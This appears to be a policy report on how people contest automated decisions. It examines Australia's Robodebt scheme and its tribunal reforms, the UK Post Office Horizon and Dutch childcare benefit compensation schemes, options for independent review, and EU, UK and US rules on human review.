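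An internal recommendation from May 2018 offers a more convincing explanation. It advised against challenging a ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme, so it was safer to lose quietly at the first level. The department did not mention the adverse rulings to other applicants or to the tribunal members who heard their cases, although Kyrou says its duty to litigate fairly required it to tell the tribunal about Carney's. Nobody told the head of the Department of Social Services about the rulings either, although the law required the head to take relevant tribunal decisions into account.

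### The ombudsman and the missing advice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and asked whether it was lawful. The Department of Social Services supplied new advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or cases. The department at first withheld the 2014 advice. When the ombudsman pressed for it, officials handed it over and falsely said that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns.

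In an April 2017 report, the ombudsman criticised many of the scheme's technical faults but accepted that it produced accurate debts from the information available. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The report made the scheme harder to stop, partly because the ombudsman had depended on the departments for evidence.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. One, a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The other had misled officials in that department while they prepared the original proposal for cabinet.

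The departments could also avoid acting on legal advice they had requested. In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

### Two court cases

The scheme ended because two people went to the Federal Court, whose judgments are public and have far more authority than a first-level tribunal ruling. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse in Melbourne, brought the first case in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised the department that averaging could not prove her debt. The department could defend the method and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt using other evidence and hope the case would end without one. It chose to recalculate, and the debt fell to zero.

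The department's former general counsel, Matthew Roser, told the inquiry that her sworn statement to the court had made her account of her earnings more credible. InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023) reports that this angered Holmes, because other people had told the department the same thing without success.

Masterton's case still led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady. The government then settled the second case, brought by a woman named Amato, on terms that included a public declaration by the court that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final, a minister announced that the department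 would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

A class action began the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose part of it, and the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to 381,000 people, and Carney puts the total of refunds and cancelled debts at $1.751 billion. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Some class members later appealed because they thought the compensation was inadequate. A settlement of that appeal was announced in September 2025 and added $475 million. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026.

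### The price of losing one case

Masterton's case shows why a deployer may be happy to concede. Divided among 794,000 debts, $1.751 billion comes to about $2,200 each. Conceding one debt of that size cost the department $2,200. Losing a case that set a precedent could cost it the whole $1.751 billion. If N is the number of similar debts and they are all the same size, conceding is cheaper than fighting whenever

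chance of losing and setting a precedent > 1 / N

Here 1/N is about one in 794,000, so a department that cared only about money would concede unless it was almost certain to win. It could also afford to concede repeatedly. If 400 people reached the tribunal and the department conceded every case, it would pay about $900,000.

This rough calculation ignores legal costs and the value of a precedent in the department's favour. It doesn't show that officials thought this way, although the May 2018 recommendation comes close to showing that they did. But it shows why a claimant can win without helping anyone else. Once the department had cancelled Masterton's debt, she had little left to sue over, and courts usually don't rule when there is no dispute to decide.

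A class action makes conceding more expensive, because the deployer then has to pay the whole group. A settlement can also help other people if it includes a public declaration, as Amato's did. Both require someone with a good case, a lawyer and the patience to continue after the deployer offers to pay. Such a person may take years to appear. Carney notes that tribunals, courts and other safeguards have also failed in similar welfare cases abroad, such as the Dutch childcare benefit affair.

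The cost of changing the software also discourages general fixes. British judges found fault with how Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, treated earnings that arrived on irregular dates. Carney reports that the government avoided a general change by arguing that rebuilding the system would cost too much. As a program handles more cases, a fault harms more people and this excuse becomes stronger.

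### Learning from a lost appeal

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the two departments identify tribunal rulings with wider significance and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such rulings. It also wanted a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, which had helped to hide how Robodebt worked.

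The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined whether four federal agencies, which together accounted for almost 96% of the tribunal's new cases, learned from cases they lost. None had published a commitment to learn from the tribunal's rulings, and only the two that handle workers' compensation and disability support had an agency-wide internal strategy. In many cases, an agency only sent its documents and did not attend the hearing. Some agencies left tribunal cases to fairly junior lawyers and treated each ruling as relevant to that case alone.

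The ombudsman recommended that senior managers get a quarterly report on trends in tribunal cases, including how often the tribunal overturned the agency and how often the agency settled. Counting settlements matters most for the problem in Masterton's case. If an agency settles 50 disputes about the same line of code, no tribunal will have ruled on it, but a manager who sees all 50 together can tell that something is wrong. The manager can still do nothing, because the recommendation gives nobody outside the agency the power to require action.

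### A tribunal that can raise the alarm

A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Parliament designed its powers partly in response to Robodebt. The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases, and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must consider. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that had lost its funding in 2015. The council can investigate systemic problems, and when the president refers one to it, the agency concerned has three months to report what it has done about the problem.

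Kyrou, a judge who became the new tribunal's president, argued before the law passed that these powers would probably have exposed Robodebt by March 2017. He conceded that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by settling on terms that favoured the applicant. But the president could have alerted ministers and the council at the same time, even if the department settled.

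This is an improvement, because a deployer can no longer avoid dealing with a problem just by paying one person. It might still have been too slow. By March 2017 the program had used averages against about 100,000 people. At 20,000 letters a week, the department could have sent another 260,000 during the three months it had to prepare its report.

Whether a decision is published also depends on the tribunal's own choices. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Second-level hearings in these cases are no longer public, so outsiders now rely more on the tribunal to notice which rulings matter.

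### The first test of the new powers

The new system soon faced a dispute about another error. For years, when someone's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, the government's computers had divided the pay between the fortnights in a way the law didn't allow. This produced at least 100,000 wrong payments, some too high and some too low. In August 2024, in a case called FTXB, a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled on how the law worked and cast doubt on the method the government was using to recalculate the debts.

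In October the Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate them using its own interpretation of the law instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this significant enough to add a postscript to a finished report. In December the new tribunal's president referred the dispute to the council, the first formal referral it had received. The council decided in March 2025 not to investigate.

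Soon after Robodebt, the department again declined to follow a tribunal, but the two episodes differ in important ways. The FTXB ruling and the department's disagreement with it were both public. Carney also credits officials with suspending debt recovery fairly promptly. The question then went to higher courts, which could settle it for everyone. A majority of the Federal Court disagreed with the tribunal, and in 2026 the High Court dismissed an appeal against that judgment. An agency that had immediately followed the tribunal in every case would have had to change its method again.

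Parliament also changed the law retrospectively and set up a compensation scheme. Unlike an insurer or a platform, a government that runs an automated system can ask Parliament to make its past decisions lawful. That may be sensible when nobody can reconstruct what people earned each fortnight 20 years ago, but then even a clear win in court may not protect the people who come afterwards.

### A bad scheme that breaks no law

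Carney tests the reforms by imagining another scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality, such as a program that makes bad predictions the law permits officials to use. The Federal Court could not stop this scheme, because it would be lawful. The tribunal could correct only the cases it saw, perhaps one in 2,000. The president could report a pattern to the minister, but the minister might have announced the expected savings in the last budget and have a strong reason to defend them.

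He concludes that the reforms now give individuals fairly good protection but are "quite insufficient" for faults that affect everyone. The unlawful cancellation of job seekers' payments between 2022 and 2024 supports his conclusion. The new tribunal neither detected nor referred the problem, and officials took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising it.

Carney wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He would also give people a right to see the code of any system used in welfare, even if a supplier considers it a trade secret. If no company would sell to the government on those terms, he would have the government build its own software. That could be expensive, and he gives no estimate. Complete openness might help a few people cheat a fraud detection program. But it would have carried little risk in Robodebt, where publishing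 one line of arithmetic would have let any accountant see the mistake.

Carney is not neutral about these reforms, because the department ignored his own ruling. Neither is Kyrou, who heads the tribunal that received the new powers. They disagree less than it may seem, because Kyrou's argument is about a scheme like Robodebt, in which tribunal members had already spotted the error, while Carney worries about schemes that produce few appeals or break no law.

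The regulator does not yet exist. The government consulted on rules for automated decisions in November 2024 and promised in July 2026 to develop a framework for federal agencies, but Carney found too little detail in the promise to be optimistic. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had called for stronger regulation in March, after the anti-corruption findings. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose when they use a program for decisions that significantly affect people, but not to explain how the program works.

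### Automation in disability support

Some new rules already deal with automation in particular programmes. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for disabled people, and a 2026 bill amends its governing Act to let a computer program take certain administrative actions. In its explanatory memorandum, the government says that human officials will keep an important role and people will keep their rights to review. When a program has made a decision, the notice must tell the person so. Carney writes about the provisions as already part of the Act.

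He considers the notice promising if people can understand it and learn enough from it to object. Someone who knows that a program made the decision can at least ask whether it had the right records. Telling people only that the decision was automated wouldn't have helped much in Robodebt, because by 2018 anyone who followed the news already knew that a computer was raising the debts. Even experienced lawyers who challenged the scheme in court did not know exactly how it calculated them.

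Carney (2026), in *Carney Public Lecture 2025*, argues that people who depend on social services such as the NDIS have even weaker ways to correct a single decision or a systemic fault than people in social security. If a tribunal finds that the software misread one person's records, the agency has to correct that decision, but it still decides whether to check other people's records for the same mistake.

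## Compensation schemes run by the institution at fault

Helen Marsh got her benefit back from a clerk, but she had to ask another officer of the same agency for the £60 the mistake cost her at the bank. When a system has failed thousands of people, the institution that ran it may likewise decide who was harmed and what they are owed. Refunding money the institution took can be fairly simple, as with many Robodebt refunds, because the amount is in its own ledgers. Putting a figure on a lost business or a bankruptcy is much harder.

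Britain's Post Office and the Dutch finance ministry both ran compensation schemes for harm they had caused. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, used no AI. The Dutch tax authority did use a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases, but much of the damage came from a legal rule that people applied.

### Shortfalls that did not exist

Postmasters, who run most British post offices, work under contract and are not Post Office employees. The Post Office made them repay money missing from their branch accounts, which from 1999 they had to keep on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters complained almost at once, but the Post Office maintained that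 the data was always accurate.

The Post Office investigated shortfalls in postmasters' accounts itself and, until 2013, prosecuted postmasters in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. A postmaster could see that the screen showed £3,000 missing, but not why. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and when postmasters later sued, the Post Office at first resisted handing it over. Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted, and thousands repaid losses that weren't real.

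About 555 people sued the Post Office as a group and won two major judgments in 2019. The Post Office then settled, but each person's share covered only a fraction of their losses. Courts began to quash convictions in December 2020, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

### How the Horizon Shortfall Scheme worked

The settlement left out postmasters who had not sued. For them, the Post Office opened the Horizon Shortfall Scheme in May 2020. As the inquiry describes it, a claim went through these steps:

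1. A Post Office employee checked whether the claimant was eligible, which required a direct contract with the Post Office.
2. An employee searched the available data for a shortfall.
3. The Post Office's law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, estimated what each part of the claim was worth.
4. An independent advisory panel, made up of a senior lawyer and experts in accountancy and retail, recommended a sum.
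5. The Post Office approved an offer. The business department, which funded the payments, also had to approve some of them.
6. A claimant who refused the offer could have two meetings with the Post Office, then mediation, and finally go to arbitration, or to the small claims court if the claim was worth less than £10,000.

Claims of £8,000 or less skipped the search and the legal estimate, and the Post Office paid most of them fairly quickly.

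The panel had no say over eligibility, and the scheme gave rejected claimants no independent person to turn to. Parag Patel managed a post office inside a shop in South Wales. He told the inquiry that he had been held responsible for Horizon shortfalls there, but the Post Office refused his claim because its contract was with the retail chain that employed him. The chain then tried to give him its own right to claim. He said that many months later the Post Office had still not decided whether that made him eligible.

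Claimants also had to work out what to ask for. They could claim for knock-on losses such as a failed business, but the Post Office published no guidance on these until late September 2020, about two months before the deadline. It paid nothing towards legal advice until it had made an offer. In a YouGov survey of 1,430 claimants, carried out for the inquiry, 74% said they had received no help from anyone before applying.

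### First offers and later outcomes

By the end of July 2024, 84% of people who had received an offer had accepted one. But in the survey, only 15% of those who accepted did so because they were happy with the sum, and 59% were dissatisfied with it. Williams suggested that some were worn down by delay or desperate for money.

The Post Office offered the full amount to 73% of people who claimed less than £20,000, compared with 26% of those who claimed more than £100,000. Large claims are harder to prove and may be inflated, so the gap alone doesn't show that the Post Office offered too little.

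Claimants' lawyers, however, gave the inquiry examples of offers that rose by more than £100,000 after the claimant refused the first one. Lorna Gratton, the government's representative on the Post Office board, testified that the law firm was "legalistic" in its approach and in some cases aimed for the cheapest outcome within the range of fair settlements. Williams found her persuasive and concluded that the Post Office and its advisers had too often been needlessly adversarial over difficult claims.

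The advisory panels did not prevent this, although the Post Office never offered less than a panel recommended. Each panel started from an estimate by the Post Office's own lawyers, and Williams thought panels had sometimes taken the same legalistic approach.

The Post Office could not afford the claims, and in March 2021 the government formally agreed to pay them. The government department that had to approve offers in the most difficult cases therefore had the main financial incentive to keep payments low. The Post Office may simply have gone on treating claimants as opponents in a lawsuit.

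In 2024 the government let claimants take a fixed £75,000 instead of having their claims assessed, and topped up anyone who had already settled for less. About 1,800 of the 2,424 people who had settled qualified for a top-up. Ministers chose £75,000 largely to match another Horizon scheme, so the top-ups don't prove that the earlier settlements were too low. Williams was inclined to think that many of those who were topped up ended up with more than they had lost.

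About 80% of the money the scheme has paid out did not depend on an individual assessment. According to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the scheme had paid out £1,026 million, including about £704 million in fixed sums and £120 million in top-ups. If all 1,800 people took their top-up, it averaged about £67,000, so they had first settled for roughly £8,000 each.

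People with larger losses had to risk the fixed sum of £75,000 to seek more. Suppose a postmaster thinks she lost £110,000, and expects a 60% chance of being awarded that sum and a 40% chance of only £50,000. An assessment would get her £86,000 on average, but if she is awarded £50,000, she can't go back to the £75,000. At first, claimants also had to make this choice without funded legal advice, which Williams called "unconscionable and wholly unfair". He recommended that they should be able to return to the fixed sum for three months after their first assessed offer. Ministers agreed in October 2025 to fund the advice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th October 2025* (2025). They also agreed that people who had taken the fixed sum could ask an independent person for permission to appeal.

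### An appeal route five years later

The scheme's original dispute procedure hardly worked. Claimants spent an average of 69 weeks in it, including 62 before they finished the first round of meetings with the Post Office. Nobody had reached arbitration, and one reason may have been the cost. A Post Office witness suggested that claimants would have to pay half of the arbitrator's fees and all of their own legal costs.

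A government advisory board recommended an independent appeal process in June 2023, and one opened in May 2025. The business department first assesses the claim afresh and may raise the offer. If the two sides still disagree, the case can go to an independent panel, whose decision binds the department. A senior lawyer can then increase the award if the panel made a serious error. Claimants who appeal keep at least the best offer that the Post Office made them.

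Some postmasters objected that the department was no more independent than the Post Office, because it owned the company and paid the claims. Williams saw the department's stage as a negotiation and left it in place. The panel can examine the facts and the amount for itself. That kind of review was missing in the European housing benefit case.

Few people have got that far. By the end of July 2026, 527 people or companies had passed the eligibility check, but only 120 had submitted everything the department needed and 26 had settled. The department had made a first offer within 40 working days to 88% of those with complete claims. At a hearing in January 2026, the minister responsible, Blair McDougall, accepted that appeals produced higher awards but denied that the first offers were deliberately low, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). As with other appeals, the awards made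 on appeal don't show how far the offers that weren't appealed fell short.

### What the inquiry concluded about redress

Williams accepted that the Post Office and ministers sincerely wanted redress to be "full, fair and prompt", but found that they had too often failed to provide it. In January 2025, 314 claims from the scheme's first six months were still unresolved. He blamed much of the delay on the lack of an independent person with overall responsibility for getting claims settled.

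He recommended appointing a senior lawyer to do that job and requiring the Post Office to offer at least what the panel recommended. He also wanted the government to create a permanent public body to run future compensation schemes. But he did not want to take this scheme away from the Post Office. He reasoned that only the Post Office could readily check for shortfalls, and that the department that would replace it already made the final decisions on complex cases.

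Parliament's Business and Trade Committee disagreed and called for the Post Office's removal from every scheme. In June 2025 the government took over compensation for people whose convictions the courts had quashed, but it left the Shortfall Scheme with the Post Office. In March 2026 the committee still considered the scheme slow and its offers too low, according to Beyond the Vote's *16th Report* (2026). *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported in October that 87% of claims had been settled and payments had passed £1.7 billion.

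### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax authority, which ran the benefit, used a model to score applications for risk. Employees checked the applications with the highest scores, but the model did not give them the reasons for a score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Separately from the model, investigators also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

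What happened next depended on how the authority read the law. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid all of her share could lose the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove that she paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The authority would demand the full €10,000. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed much less:

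€10,000 × (500 / 12,000) ≈ €417

Parents had to object to the authority itself before they could go to court. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits had stopped in 2014 during an investigation of one agency. The authority had taken far too long over their objections, and had told parents that their evidence was insufficient without explaining what was missing. The ombudsman called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo advising that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

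For years, the courts offered parents little protection. The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, held that the law required the all-or-nothing approach, and lower courts mostly followed. A parent could therefore prove nearly everything she had paid and still lose, and each loss gave the authority another ruling to rely on. In October 2019, although Parliament had not changed the law, the division ruled that the authority could award a benefit for the costs a parent had proved, and had to consider whether demanding the money back was proportionate. In a 2021 review of its own record, the division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

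A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and criticised the courts as well as the tax authority and ministers. The government resigned the following month.

### Recovery under the same ministry

The finance ministry, which was responsible for the tax authority, set up a separate organisation to compensate parents. This organisation first checks for signs that the authority wronged the parent. If it finds any, it pays at least €30,000, however small the loss, and then makes a fuller assessment. Parents who lost more can ask for additional damages, and an outside committee advises on these requests. Parents who disagree with a decision can object to the same organisation, which takes advice from another outside committee. They can then go to court, with a final appeal to the division that upheld the strict rule until 2019.

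Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the organisation had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The government set aside about €500 million in 2020, but by 2022 its estimate had passed €5 billion, and it kept rising. The flat payment reached many people quickly but also attracted applications from people whom the authority had not wronged, and all the applications needed checking. Parents with serious losses waited years, and courts ordered penalty payments because the organisation kept missing its legal deadlines. In January 2025 a committee led by Chris van Dam, who had also chaired the parliamentary investigation, urged the government to promise less and do more.

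### Where the two schemes left control

| Question | Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Dutch recovery operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test for harm? | The Post Office set the eligibility rules, with the department's involvement in how the scheme worked | The finance ministry designed the main rules, and Parliament later put them into law |
| Who holds the records? | The Post Office and Fujitsu | The benefits authority |
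| Who bears the burden of proof? | The Post Office looks for a shortfall in its data; claimants who want an assessment must support their other losses | The recovery organisation examines the old files; parents must show that any additional loss is plausible |
| Who hears appeals? | At first the Post Office, with arbitration as a last resort; since 2025 the department, then an independent panel | The recovery organisation, then the courts |

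Dutch parents could always take their cases outside the institution by going to court, though this did not make the process quick. British claimants had no similar option within their scheme until 2025, apart from an arbitration process that nobody used.

In the British Post Office Horizon case, officials promised "full and fair" redress from the start but left the phrase vague for a long time, and the inquiry had to ask them what it meant. Williams, the inquiry's chair, thought it should mean the top of the range a court would award, or more where fairness required it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025), a joint statement with the Post Office, gave the official definition, so the two institutions that made the offers also defined what a fair offer was.

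Both schemes were more generous than a court about proof. The British panels generally accepted a claimant's account unless something contradicted it, partly because the Post Office had taken or destroyed some of the postmasters' papers. But the panels could do this only for claims that reached them, after the Post Office had looked for the shortfall in its own data. In the Netherlands, parents who asked for their files in 2019 received page after page of blacked-out text.

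### The case for letting the institution run it

The strongest reason for an institution to run its own scheme is its access to the records. McDougall relied on this reason when he refused to move the Shortfall Scheme to the department, and Williams had accepted much the same argument. But the institution can supply the records without making the decisions. In the scheme for the people who had sued as a group, the department decided the claims and the Post Office only supplied documents. The Post Office was slow to produce them, so an outside decision-maker needs some way to make the institution hand over records promptly.

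The second reason is speed. The Post Office launched its scheme within about five months of the settlement, but it had expected a few hundred claims and received 2,417 eligible ones by the end of November 2020. It could not make offers until March 2021, when the government agreed to fund them. Payments sped up mainly after the government introduced the fixed sum, which requires only a check for a shortfall. The Post Office's knowledge of its own files did not lead to quick decisions on assessed claims.

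The department was also slow. Two years after it opened the scheme for the group that had sued, about 188 of 492 claims were unresolved, even though some claimants had taken a fixed sum. Replacing the Post Office with the department would therefore probably not have solved the problem. Much of the difficulty came from the claims themselves, which could involve decades-old accounts, ruined businesses and illness.

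Leaving compensation to the institution at fault also did not avoid the work of setting up a new organisation in either the Post Office or the Dutch case. The Post Office had to build a compensation unit, with several committees to oversee it, and had paid its law firm £67 million by December 2024. The government then added the appeal panel and its secretariat. The Dutch ministry built a large new organisation. Williams thought a single scheme for all Horizon victims would have been better if officials had planned one in 2020 or 2021. By the time he considered the question, switching would have meant more delay. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, had supported moving the Shortfall Scheme to the department, but by May 2026 he was defending the Post Office's decision to keep the remaining cases, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Post Office relating to the Committee's report*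 (2026).

Some outside help came from an individual rather than a new body. In 2022 the Post Office and lawyers for most of the people with quashed convictions asked Lord Dyson, a former Supreme Court judge, what a court would award for harm such as imprisonment and distress. He studied ten sample cases and gave his opinion that July. The opinion was not binding, but by April 2023 the Post Office had settled 55 of the 69 claims it had received for this kind of harm. For lost earnings and other financial losses, which his opinion did not cover, it had settled four of 14 claims.

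## Ways to separate the functions, and what each costs

The Post Office and the Dutch finance ministry kept control of compensation and brought in more outsiders after claimants had waited for years. A government can instead settle in advance who should operate a system, hold the evidence, decide disputes and pay for errors. The table lists five designs, starting with the one closest to the deployer.

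| Design | Functions it moves | Failure it addresses | Time | Money and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off internal reviewer | Deciding, but only to other staff | Staff who defend their own decisions or their manager's software | Days or weeks | Cheap; reviewers know the rules and the records |
| Automatic referral | Deciding, in every case the deployer upholds | People who give up after losing internally | Adds weeks to each upheld case | A file and a fee for each upheld case; outside specialists |
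| Certified outside body paid by levy | Deciding, and control over the reviewers' income | Reviewers who depend on the deployer for work | Weeks or months | A charge on deployers; expertise in one field |
| Public tribunal | Deciding, and some of the evidence if it can order disclosure | Deployers that ignore rulings or withhold records | Often many months | Public money; strong on law, weak on software |
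| Regulator or auditor of the whole system | Evidence, and part of operating if it can suspend the system | Errors nobody contests, and faults that affect everyone | Months for an investigation; sampling can run all year | Scarce technical staff, who need access to the system |

The deployer still pays for its errors in all five designs. If it paid nothing, it would have less reason to avoid them.

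### From another desk to another institution

Helen Marsh's agency could separate its review unit from the income-matching program by having the review clerk report to a manager who did not choose, configure or run the program. The clerk could look up how the program treats late wages, and would have to report any fault she found to someone with the power to fix it. This arrangement needs few extra staff and would not have made Helen wait longer. But one director would still be responsible for both the program and the reviews, and a firm with four employees has nobody independent of the program to supervise reviews.

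Automatic referral costs more, because somebody has to prepare a file even when the person has accepted the decision. How much each correction costs depends on how often the outside reviewer disagrees:

Cost per corrected decision = cost of reviewing one case / share of cases reversed

Suppose each referral costs $400 in staff time and fees. If the reviewer reverses 9% of cases, as in Medicare Advantage, each correction costs about $4,400. That is reasonable for correcting a decision about an operation, but not one about a deleted comment. The estimate leaves out errors that insurers correct earlier because they know an outsider will review their decisions. A legislature could limit referral to cases above a certain value, although an amount that is trivial to an insurer may be a month's rent to the person claiming it.

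The way deployers pay for a certified body affects their incentive to reduce disputes. Suppose ten insurers of equal size share a body that hears 50,000 disputes a year at $200 each. An equal levy costs each insurer $1 million. If one insurer halves its 5,000 disputes by improving its decisions, the body saves $500,000, but that insurer's share of the saving is only $50,000. If it paid for each dispute, it would save the full $500,000, but it could save the same amount by discouraging people from appealing. Charging it only for the cases it loses would therefore be fairer to people with weak claims and to the insurer.

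A regulator could collect the charge, pay reviewers a fixed fee and assign the cases, much as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. The EU's platform dispute bodies instead collect their fees from the platform, and the user picks the body.

A public tribunal can bind the deployer, and some tribunals can order it to hand over records. But this takes time and usually public money. Tribunal members are good at judging whether a witness is telling the truth, but few could examine a model. A tribunal also deals only with the case before it unless, like Australia's new tribunal, it has a duty to report wider faults.

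A regulator or auditor can test a system without waiting for a complaint. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the telephone help line run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. The line opened in 1974, and four years later a congressional committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to test it. In a small first test, the IRS answered about 96% of calls, and about 87% of its answers were correct. When staff passed callers with harder questions to a specialist, those callers got a correct answer only 79% of the time.

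The IRS often objected to the GAO's survey methods, so in 1988 it started its own programme of test calls. The GAO checked this programme the following year and found it reliable. The programme still runs, and the IRS reported 90.4% accuracy in 2023.

The auditor was also useful when the IRS tried automation. In a 1989 pilot, software guided help-line staff through the questions to ask callers, and preliminary results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The GAO then pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to keep funding the experiment without more testing. The help line gave advice and didn't decide anyone's tax, but as with many automated decisions, people who got a wrong answer usually had no way of knowing, so complaints would have revealed little.

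### What the law now requires

Most current rules on automated decisions require a human somewhere in the process. Hardly any require that person to work for another institution.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a deployer relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, Article 22(3) lets the person give their point of view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller". The controller is normally the deployer, so the review normally stays inside the institution that made the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The agency can therefore owe people a review even though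 the lenders decide who gets a loan.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many of those used to decide on public benefits, credit and jobs. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The design must also help overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, though knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but lets deployers organise the oversight as they like.

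These overseers watch the system while it runs, and neither article requires them to hear complaints. The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are possible exceptions for police and border control.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which may not be long enough. The average British benefit appeal lasts 37 weeks. In an EU country with similar delays, a deployer could delete the logs before the hearing unless another law required it to keep them.

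The duties in both articles were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. The Act covers a private deployer's high-risk system already in use in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. This gives a bank that installs credit-scoring software before then a reason to avoid significant design changes.

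Two individual rights kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't include a review of the decision. The rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer might argue that nobody can use the right before then.

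The other right, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. This is a different institution, but it only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, not decide whether a claimant should have received a benefit. The European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the reason that EU and national law already provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed.

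The program in Helen's case would probably fall outside the Act. An AI system, as defined in an annotated version of *Article 86*, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Software that compares two numbers under a rule someone wrote is unlikely to meet that definition, and so is the averaging in Robodebt.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask the platform to review important decisions, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Unusually among these rules, the directive protects the staff who oversee the software from dismissal for overriding it, which addresses a pressure on internal reviewers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

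California's privacy regulations let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations don't bind government agencies. The version of Colorado's AI law passed in 2024 provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

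Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of Article 22. Companies may now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, without needing a contract or consent, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The White House budget office's 2025 guidance for US federal agencies calls for a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when AI plays a large part in important decisions. Ho and colleagues report that it also calls for agencies to test AI systems before buying them and to keep testing them under real-world conditions. The guidance does not cover state unemployment offices such as Michigan's.

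Some older American rules are stricter about who decides. Federal policy reserves decisions on unemployment benefits for "merit staff", civil servants whom states hire under rules meant to keep politics out of individual cases. Ho and colleagues think some state AI tools already do work that this policy reserves for people. In food assistance, the equivalent law covers "personnel", so an agency might argue that it doesn't apply to software.

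| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Requires a human? | A different human from the first decision-maker? | A different institution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | In force | Yes, on request | No, though software made the first decision | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Yes, to oversee the system | Two people for remote biometric identification | No |
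| EU AI Act, Article 85 | In force | No | No | Yes, but it need not decide the person's case |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | In force, with doubts about its reach | No, only an explanation | No | No |
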